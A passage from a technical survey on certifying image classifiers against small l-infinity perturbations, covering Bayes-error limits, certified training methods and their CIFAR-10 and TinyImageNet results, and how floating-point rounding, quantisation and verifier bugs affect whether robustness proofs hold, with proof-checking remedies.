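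The theorems also do not determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Doubling an image's width and height doubles $\sqrt d$, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. If the added pixels carry no new detail, a classifier could therefore tolerate twice the noise, and the certified l-infinity radius would stay the same. On this reasoning, higher-resolution images need not be harder to certify, but this does not change the demanding figure for CIFAR-10.

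### Overlapping classes

The last limit would apply even to a perfect verifier with unlimited time. If two classes overlap, so that the same image can belong to either, every classifier makes some mistakes, and the lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, showed that requiring robustness raises this minimum, because the classifier must give the same answer throughout a ball that may include inputs from another class.

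To illustrate the effect, suppose that each input is a single number and two classes are equally common, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 6 and class B from 5 to 11. Any classifier gets half of the cases between 5 and 6 wrong because the classes overlap there, so the best possible accuracy is 11/12, or 91.7%. Now suppose that the classifier must give the correct answer everywhere within 0.5 of each input. Each class A input between 4 and 6 can be paired with the class B input exactly 1 above it. The intervals around the two inputs share an endpoint, where the classifier can give only one answer, so at least one input in each pair fails. These pairs contain a third of all inputs, so at least a sixth of all inputs must fail. A boundary at 5.5 achieves this limit, with a robust accuracy of 83.3%. If a gap wider than 1 separated the classes, requiring robustness would not lower the best possible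 accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy. If so, the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues reached is close to the limit. The principle behind the limit is a theorem, but the 67.49% figure depends on an estimate of how often each possible image occurs and how likely each label is for it. Nobody knows the true distribution, and 60,000 images provide little evidence of how classes overlap in 3,072 dimensions.

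Other evidence suggests that the estimated ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255 is too low. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in l-infinity, or 54 brightness steps, so balls of radius 8/255 around them are far from overlapping. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura trained a network that keeps about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. If the ceiling is correct, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples within 2/255, a quarter of the radius it searched, on at least 6% of the test images.

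## Training experiments: how much accuracy can be certified

The approximation theorems allow for networks that are both accurate and easy to certify, but ordinary training does not produce them, and neither does training against attacks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks and ran a complete verifier for up to 600 seconds on each of the first 500 test images. At radius 2/255, the network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the images. At 8/255, it certified none.

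### What makes a network easy to certify

Part of the difficulty comes from the weights, whatever function they compute. Take a hidden unit whose input $\hat h$ ranges from 1 to 3 over the ball. It is stable and simply returns $\hat h$. Two ReLUs can do the same job:

$$\hat h = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat h - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - \hat h).$$

Both new units are unstable. At $\hat h = 2$, their triangle relaxations allow any total from 1.5 to 2.5, while the true value is 2. The function is unchanged, but a verifier now has to split cases to get an exact answer. The ReluSplitter benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses this effect. According to Ladner and colleagues, it makes stable units in existing networks unstable, which makes each network's properties harder to verify without changing its function.

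Certified training searches for weights that make the bounds tighter. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared several such methods and found that the resulting networks have sparser activations, meaning fewer units are on for a given image. A unit that stays off across the whole ball is stable and adds no error to the bounds.

### Losses from attacks and losses from bounds

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins:

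$$\mathcal L(m) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

The ideal loss for robustness would use the worst point in the ball, but finding that point is as hard as exact verification. Training against attacks uses the worst point that PGD finds, which gives a loss $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ that is never above the true worst case. Certified training uses a verifier's lower bounds on the margins instead. With IBP bounds, this gives a loss $\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}$ that is never below the true worst case. Gowal and colleagues minimise

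$$\kappa\,\mathcal L(m(x)) + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1, so the network first learns to classify unaltered images. $\kappa$ then falls while the radius grows from zero. The original method needed hundreds of passes through the training data to increase the radius gradually, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

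The earlier network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows how the IBP loss affects the weights. If its first-layer weights are multiplied by a positive number $w$, the smallest margin in the ball is $2.5 - 2w\varepsilon$, but the IBP bound is $2.5 - 4w\varepsilon$. Raising $w$ lowers the bound twice as fast as it lowers the true margin, so training on the bound pushes $w$ down harder than robustness requires. In a deep network, this effect, called over-regularisation, can leave the units responding too weakly to tell the classes apart.

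Two newer methods reduce the pressure by combining attacks with bounds. SABR, from 2023, runs an attack and then computes IBP bounds only for a small box around the point it found. MTL-IBP, from 2024, computes both losses for the full ball and mixes them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. For the two-input network with $w = 1$ and radius 1, the losses are as follows.

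| Training loss | Margin it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that finds $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| SABR with a box of radius 0.1 around $(0.9, 0)$ | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.60 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The attack finds the true worst point in this example. On a real network, the attack may miss that point, and the SABR and MTL-IBP losses can then be lower than the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the whole ball after training.

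### Results from 2020 to 2026

The table gives the standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of ReLU networks before the slash and their certified accuracy after it, both in percent. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. CROWN-IBP computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. Kaulen and colleagues collected the figures up to 2024 from the methods' original publications.

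| Year and method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | – |
| 2021, IBP with better initial weights | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| 2023, SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| 2024, MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
| 2026, CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
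| 2026, AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| 2026, MTL-IBP retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| 2026, MTL-IBP in the verification competition (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.89 / 28.35 |

At radius 2/255, both standard and certified accuracy have risen by about 12 percentage points since 2020. At 8/255, standard accuracy has risen by 11 points, but certified accuracy has gained less than one point since 2021. De Palma trained each network six times, and the 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy at 8/255 was plus or minus half a point. Most of the differences in certified accuracy at this radius since 2021 are therefore too small to rank the methods. Results on MNIST have levelled off as well. At radius 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.00% certified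 accuracy with well-tuned plain IBP, about the same as the newest methods.

CC-Dist and AD-CERT both train a certifiable student network to imitate a teacher of the same design that was trained only against attacks. CC-Dist trains the student's last hidden layer to match the teacher's, and its loss includes IBP bounds on how far the two can differ. AD-CERT trains the student to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. Melis and colleagues point out that training with ordinary labels pushes margins ever larger, whereas a teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 90% and another 10%, the target margin between them is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

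In De Palma's repeated runs, adding a teacher while keeping everything else the same raised average certified accuracy at 2/255 from 63.51% to 64.43% and standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, it raised only standard accuracy. But the competition's network, trained with MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, has higher certified and standard accuracy at 2/255 than both teacher-based methods.

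The choice of training settings can matter more than the choice of method. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, it reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, more than four points below De Palma's result. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method on each benchmark. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, they raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 57.11% to 60.94%, and the accompanying standard accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%. Part of the newer methods' apparent lead therefore came from poor tuning of the older ones.

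Researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set, which makes certified accuracy a biased estimate of accuracy on new images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and the results were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks had fewer images to train on, that could also explain some of the drop.

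### Undecided images

The competition's networks come from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The benchmark uses ten images per network, including three that the verifier had failed to settle within that limit. Ladner and colleagues report the results for the full test sets. CNN-7 has seven layers, and the wide version has more units in each layer. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

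| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
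| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

Certified accuracy counts an image as a failure if the verifier times out before deciding it. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is therefore almost six points lower than the narrow one's, but the wide network could still be more robust. At 8/255, so few images time out that the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

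The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time. A shorter time limit may have little effect on the results. For the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, which reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the set of best trade-offs unchanged.

### Comparison with training against attacks

De Palma compares teachers and students of the same design, so the differences show roughly how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be certifiable. At 2/255, the student's accuracy is 6.7 points lower than its teacher's on standard images and 2.6 points lower under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it is 23 points lower on standard images (55.13% against 78.16%) but only 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack (36.80% against 41.62%). The verifier certifies 64.4% of the first 500 images for the student at 2/255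 and 35.8% at 8/255, compared with 1.2% and none for the teachers.

On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, the teacher, which was trained against attacks, can be certified on 17.4% of the first 500 images, about half as many as its student. Networks trained this way can therefore sometimes be certified, at least at small radii.

The gap looks much larger against the strongest attack-trained networks. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 keeps about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the 37% of De Palma's certifiable student, but it is far larger and was trained on a large number of generated images. De Palma's small teacher, also trained only against attacks, trails it by more than 30 points. Most of the difference between 74% and 37% therefore appears to come from size, data and other training choices not yet exploited in certified training. Only about five points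 appear to come from switching to certified training on a small network.

### Distance networks, which certify by construction

An l-infinity-distance network replaces the weighted sum and the ReLU with a distance. Each unit stores a vector $w$ and a number $b$ and computes

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

By the triangle inequality, if no value of $x$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then $u$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The same bound carries through each later layer, so each class score can change by at most $\varepsilon$ and each margin by at most $2\varepsilon$. If every margin at the original image exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the image is certified. Checking this takes one run of the network and no separate verifier.

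Networks built from l-infinity distance units are hard to train. Each unit computes the l-infinity distance between its input and its weight vector $w$. This distance depends only on the coordinate where the two differ most, so the gradient is zero for all the others. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) certified 35.42% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, but only with a conventional network on top of the distance units.

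Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, reached 40.06% certified accuracy with distance units alone, up from 33.30% for the same design in earlier work. Training begins with an $\ell_p$ distance, typically with $p = 8$, to spread the gradient over more values, and raises $p$ until the distance is close to l-infinity. They noticed that the robustness guarantee does not hold while $p$ is still small. With inputs of size $d$ and $L$ layers, a change to the input can grow by a factor of up to $d^{L/p}$, which is about 600 for six layers of 5,120 units at $p = 8$, so large margins early in training are not evidence of robustness. They therefore started with cross-entropy and shifted gradually to a loss that rewards robustness on correctly classified images.

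A year later, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, extended the design to units that combine sorted values. Their network, SortNet, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39%. They also proved why ReLU networks do badly when they must certify by construction in the same way. A weighted sum changes by at most $\varepsilon$ only if the absolute values of its weights add up to 1 or less. Suppose a network has to detect whether any of $d$ black-or-white pixels is white. With equal weights of $1/d$, one white pixel raises the sum by only $1/d$. The theorem shows that the certified radius on such tasks is at most $1/(2d)$, whatever such a network's depth or activation function, although a radius of 1/2 is possible. A single distance unit with $w = 0$ returns the largest pixel value and solves the task.

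This theorem applies only to networks that limit the weights of every layer. An ordinary ReLU network can compute a maximum, and a separate verifier can then prove its robustness. The experimental results for distance networks are also mixed. SortNet is 4.5 points ahead of the best ReLU network at 8/255, but it certifies 56.94% against 66.04% at 2/255, and 18.18% against 30.67% on TinyImageNet. ReLU therefore seems to be a disadvantage only at the largest of these radii. SortNet's figures also date from 2022, and ReLU networks have had four more years of tuning.

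### ImageNet

The l-infinity certified accuracies for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are for photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255, or one brightness step. SortNet reached 9.54% certified accuracy in 2022. De Palma reports an average certified accuracy of 14.12% for CC-Dist, with 28.62% standard accuracy and 18.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. A teacher network of the same design has 40.30% standard accuracy, but the verifier could not certify it on any of the first 500 images.

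For full-size images, Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million weights. Some of its questions allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark does not give a certified accuracy because it consists of separate questions about selected images. Randomized smoothing also runs on full-size images but, as the previous section showed, the l-infinity radius it certifies for them is typically less than one brightness step.

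### Weighing the explanations for the gap

Loose bounds in the final verification explain little of the gap between clean and certified accuracy at 8/255. The competition's CNN-7 classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, but at most 36.83% can be robust. At least 20% of the images are therefore classified correctly but not robustly, and no verifier could certify them. At 2/255, a perfect verifier could raise the same design's certified accuracy by at most 6.6 percentage points.

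Bounds also affect the result through training. In the two-input example, the possible pairs of hidden values fill a diamond, and IBP replaces it with a square of twice the area before the next layer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes IBP's looseness on trained networks to this repeated boxing, known as the wrapping effect. Yet training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that losses based on tighter bounds are less continuous and harder to optimise. For instance, CROWN's lower line jumps from slope 0 to slope 1 when $u$ passes $|l|$, whereas IBP bounds change smoothly enough for gradient descent. The effect may depend on the radius. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP did best on CIFAR-10 when it kept much of its linear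 bound at 2/255 and almost none of it at 8/255.

The evidence for over-regularisation is stronger. Melis and colleagues lowered the weight of the IBP loss on TinyImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Strong IBP regularisation had therefore been lowering all three. This fits the gains since 2020 at 2/255. At 8/255, however, weaker IBP regularisation has recovered standard accuracy but left certified accuracy almost unchanged, so over-regularisation of this kind cannot be the whole explanation there.

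Limited capacity is harder to judge because larger networks also take longer to verify. The wide CNN-7 has higher standard accuracy in all three settings but lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Timeouts could explain the lower certified accuracy at 2/255, but they explain less of it at 8/255, where the two networks' ranges of true robust accuracy barely overlap. Results for l2 also suggest that size is not enough. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified l2 networks to a billion weights and reports that further scaling with extra data raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

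The task itself may also limit certified accuracy, as Zhang and Sun argue. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks make many of the same mistakes, which could mean that some images are inherently difficult or that IBP-based methods fail in similar ways. SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, so the task allows more than the 35% to 36% at which ReLU networks have stalled.

Zhang and Sun estimate a ceiling of 67.49% on robust accuracy at 2/255. If they are right, then, allowing for sampling error, fewer than a quarter of the 658 images left undecided for the competition's CNN-7 can be robust, and the rest must have adversarial examples that the verifier did not find in 1,000 seconds. Longer runs on the undecided images would test the estimate directly.

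## Audits of verifiers: whether the proof holds for the network that runs

Certified accuracy is only meaningful if the verifier's proofs are correct and apply to the network in use. Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round the results of most arithmetic operations, so a proof may not hold for the network that runs. The proof itself may also be wrong, because many verifiers ignore the rounding in their own calculations and because a verifier is a large program that may contain bugs.

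### How rounding can change an answer

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store 24 significant binary digits. From $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ up to twice that number, the format can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose that a network computes a margin as the sum of four terms:

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} - 0.5.$$

The exact answer is 0.5, so the network should choose the correct class. A computer that adds from left to right loses the 1 to rounding, gets −0.5 and chooses the rival class, while one that cancels the two large terms first gets 0.5.

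Trained networks rarely contain numbers this large, but the effect depends on the ratio between the terms. Dividing all four terms by $2^{24}$ produces the same two outcomes, with no term larger than 1 and an exact margin of about 0.00000003.

The order in which a computer adds numbers when it runs a network depends on the software library, the processor and sometimes the number of images processed at once. Changing the order can change the rounding errors, so the same network can give different answers on two machines. A verifier with no rounding errors of its own could correctly prove a margin of 0.5 in exact arithmetic, and a computer running the network could still misclassify the image. Someone who supplies a network could exploit this by hiding a behaviour that appears only on certain hardware, which a verifier that analyses only the exact network cannot detect.

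### Wrong verdicts caused by rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make verifiers issue false certificates. For an already trained network, they searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also designed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. The first experiment is more worrying because nobody had built that network to deceive a verifier. But a search aimed at finding failures does not show how often they occur by chance.

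In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. The verifier's encoding with binary variables is exact in theory, but the verifier relies on a mixed-integer programming solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, and the networks exploit the solver's rounding errors. These networks were designed to fool the verifier, so the result matters most to someone who has to verify a network from an untrusted supplier.

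A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. In the example above, $2^{24} + 1$ then lies between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$. Adding the other two terms gives a margin between −0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier does not certify the input. But if it cancels the large terms first, no rounding occurs, and it certifies a margin of exactly 0.5. That certificate is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but it does not hold on a computer that adds from left to right. Outward rounding gives valid bounds for the running network only if the verifier follows the network's order of operations or allows for every possible order.

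The verifier PyRAT trades speed for this kind of protection. According to Ladner and colleagues, its bounds are sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. PyRAT can also use graphics processors to handle large networks, but its developers do not extend the guarantee to computations on graphics processors. The tool ran on a machine without a graphics processor in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and on a machine with one in 2026.

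### Networks stored with fewer bits

Quantisation changes a network much more than ordinary rounding does. Engineers may store each weight in eight bits or fewer to save memory and energy, and may also round the values of the hidden units.

The earlier example with two ReLUs has the margin $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$, whose smallest value within radius $\varepsilon$ is $2.5 - 2\varepsilon$. At radius 1.2, this is 0.1, so the network is certified at that radius. Now suppose a device stores parameters as whole numbers and rounds 2.5 to 2. At the input $(1.2, 0)$, class B still scores 2.4, but class A scores only 2, so the answer changes despite the certificate. Certificates for radii below 1 still hold, because the quantised network's smallest margin is $2 - 2\varepsilon$.

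More generally, if quantisation changes the margin by at most $e$ anywhere in the ball, a proof that the original margin stays above $e$ also covers the quantised network. In the example, $e$ is 0.5.

The alternative is to verify the quantised network itself. If only the weights are rounded, it is still a ReLU network, and an ordinary verifier can analyse it. If the hidden values are rounded too, each unit's output changes in steps, and the verifier has to handle many more pieces than the two of a ReLU. The 2026 verification competition included an extreme case, traffic-sign classifiers in which most weights are either −1 or 1. The most successful tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved that any of them held.

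### Rounding errors and ordinary margins

How much rounding matters depends on its size compared with the margin. For a sum of $n$ products $w_i z_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard bound on the error, valid for any order of additions, is approximately

$$n \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot \sum_i |w_i z_i|.$$

For a unit with 1,000 inputs whose input-weight products have absolute values that add up to 10, the rounding error is at most about 0.0006. It is usually much smaller because rounding errors partly cancel. Later layers can enlarge it. If the total error in a margin stays near 0.001, rounding cannot reverse an answer whose margin is at least 0.5 throughout the ball.

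Most certificates lack this assurance because a verifier usually stops as soon as its lower bound is positive, even if the bound is tiny. The true margin may be large, but the proof does not show it. A simple precaution is to require every bound to exceed an allowance for rounding, such as 0.001, instead of zero. The verifier would then need more splits on some images and could no longer certify images whose smallest margin is below the allowance. Nobody seems to have measured how many published certificates would fail this test.

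Verifier bugs matter just as much when margins are large, because a verifier that handles a layer incorrectly can certify a network that makes large and obvious errors.

### Tests with known answers

Bugs in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult verification problems, so a proof that no other tool refutes may still be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers in the 2023 competition. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

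SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with counterexamples planted in advance. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten random inputs and placed a counterexample near the edge of the l-infinity ball around each one. They trained the network to misclassify these planted points but resist attacks elsewhere in the ball. The planted points had to be hard for attacks to find, because many verifiers begin with a quick attack and don't attempt a proof if it succeeds. They therefore aimed for a score difference of only about 0.01 in favour of the wrong class. They also trained on attacks from up to 300 earlier passes through the data, because learning to resist the latest attack often made the network vulnerable to older ones again.

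The researchers kept only the planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD could find, with PGD running 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. This left 206 of 260 counterexamples across 26 networks. On the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from an input that the network classifies correctly. They also included ten properties without planted counterexamples for each network, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

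Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers for up to 100 seconds per question. Any proof for an input with a planted counterexample had to be false.

| Networks | Planted counterexamples | Tools with false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, convolutional or fully connected | 137 | none |
| ReLU with average pooling | 20 | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT |
| Tanh | 18 | Marabou (2023 version) |
| Sigmoid | 11 | none |
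| Vision transformers | 20 | Marabou (2023 version) |

The errors with average pooling came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library's code was correct only when the window moved by its own width. Otherwise, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Because both tools used this library, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its 29 false certificates came from its connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

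The clean result for plain ReLU networks is encouraging, but it does not prove that the verifiers are sound. The test networks have at most 75 input values, and a tool that times out cannot issue a false certificate. PyRAT, for example, made no errors, but it proved only 25% of the ordinary questions on the simplest convolutional networks, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN with splitting on units.

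The correct answers in the SAT ReLU benchmark are known from logic instead of from training. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. He turned them into ReLU networks with an encoding similar to the 3-SAT construction described earlier, so only the satisfiable formulas give a counterexample. The networks severely test how carefully a verifier handles numerical error, because the counterexamples meet some of the required conditions with zero margin. In 2026 four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 questions correctly.

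### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report how many incorrect results each tool produced on the regular benchmarks of the 2026 competition. The count includes answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, so it is not a count of false certificates.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
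| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a test of distribution shift, 3 on aircraft controllers |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Five tools had no incorrect results. One of them, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

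Agate's verification was probably much more accurate than its penalty total suggests. It is an early tool, and a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. On the sentence classifiers, other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 properties, and Agate received 661 penalties, so it had probably identified nearly all of these violations correctly. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on the same benchmark could come from false certificates or from faulty counterexamples, and the totals do not separate the two.

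A low penalty count is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since an unsampled input could still violate the property. Yet 204 of these answers stood in the competition, and the tool received only two penalties.

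The vision transformer benchmark has the same weakness. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof, as its designers warn, because they removed most images with known adversarial examples. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as ground truth on benchmarks that have them. A false certificate there would then lose points even if no competing tool found the counterexample.

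### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also affects the evidence against a certificate. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance, so a claim that a property holds and a counterexample to it could both count as correct.

At radius 1.24999, the two-ReLU network has a smallest margin of 0.00002, so the property is true. The input $(1.25005, 0)$ has a margin of −0.0001, but it lies 0.00006 outside the box. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for this input as a counterexample.

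Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor, and then check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that reported a proof.
- If the output violates it only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but cannot be used to penalise another tool.

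The separate class protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's, because a real counterexample close to the decision boundary might otherwise appear false. But it also lets a tool earn points for a wrong answer. In the example, the input $(1.24999, 0)$ lies inside the box and misses a violation by 0.00002, so a tool that returns it gets full points even though the network is robust.

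Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too. Using a single version of it makes the results reproducible, but another version might classify a borderline counterexample differently. A user could avoid this ambiguity by running the candidate counterexample on the machine that will run the network.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that developers then need to verify only the checker. Omri Isac and colleagues added proof output to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

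The proof is a tree of cases like the one that branch and bound produces. In each final case, the verifier has to show that no counterexample exists, which means that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. It does so by providing a nonnegative multiplier for each inequality. In the two-ReLU example at radius 1, take the case where both units are active. Their outputs add up to $2x_1$, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

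$$x_1 \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2x_1 \le -2.5.$$

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives $0 \le -0.5$, which is impossible. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the whole proof for this case. In general, for inequalities $Av \le b$, the multipliers form a vector $y$ with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^\top A = 0, \qquad y^\top b < 0.$$

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the inequalities have no solution. Finding the right cases and multipliers can take hours, but checking them requires only going through the tree and adding up inequalities. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the sum in at least one case will not give a contradiction, and the checker will warn the user.

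The checker must not introduce new rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that verifiers export the multipliers as fractions, even if they find them with fast floating-point arithmetic, so that a checker can add them exactly. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes concerns about whether it could be trusted, including about its floating-point precision. That paper replaces it with a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves the mathematics behind the algorithm, including Farkas' lemma. The added assurance makes checking slower, so an earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose faster but unverified data structures or accept parts of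 a proof without checking them.

Proof size is the main obstacle. Gokavarapu proves that a case with $d$ variables never needs more than $d+1$ nonzero multipliers, but a proof with 100,000 cases of 10,000 variables each could still contain about a billion of them. Verifiers also record many intermediate results in case the proof needs them later. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing the unnecessary ones, the best of which reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

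Producing proofs also slows the verifier. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), large proofs use a lot of memory, and some verifiers must switch off optimisations that their proof format does not support. The paper proposes more compact proofs based on a simplified network, but describes this as work in progress. The developers of NeuralSAT have also published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

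A proof that passes an exact checker rules out rounding errors and bugs in the verifier, but it still applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. To cover the network that runs, the proof must show that every margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error in that network's computation. In the two-ReLU example, replacing 2.5 with 2.499 in the inequality would allow for an error of up to 0.001, and the same multipliers would still give a contradiction, $0 \le -0.499$.

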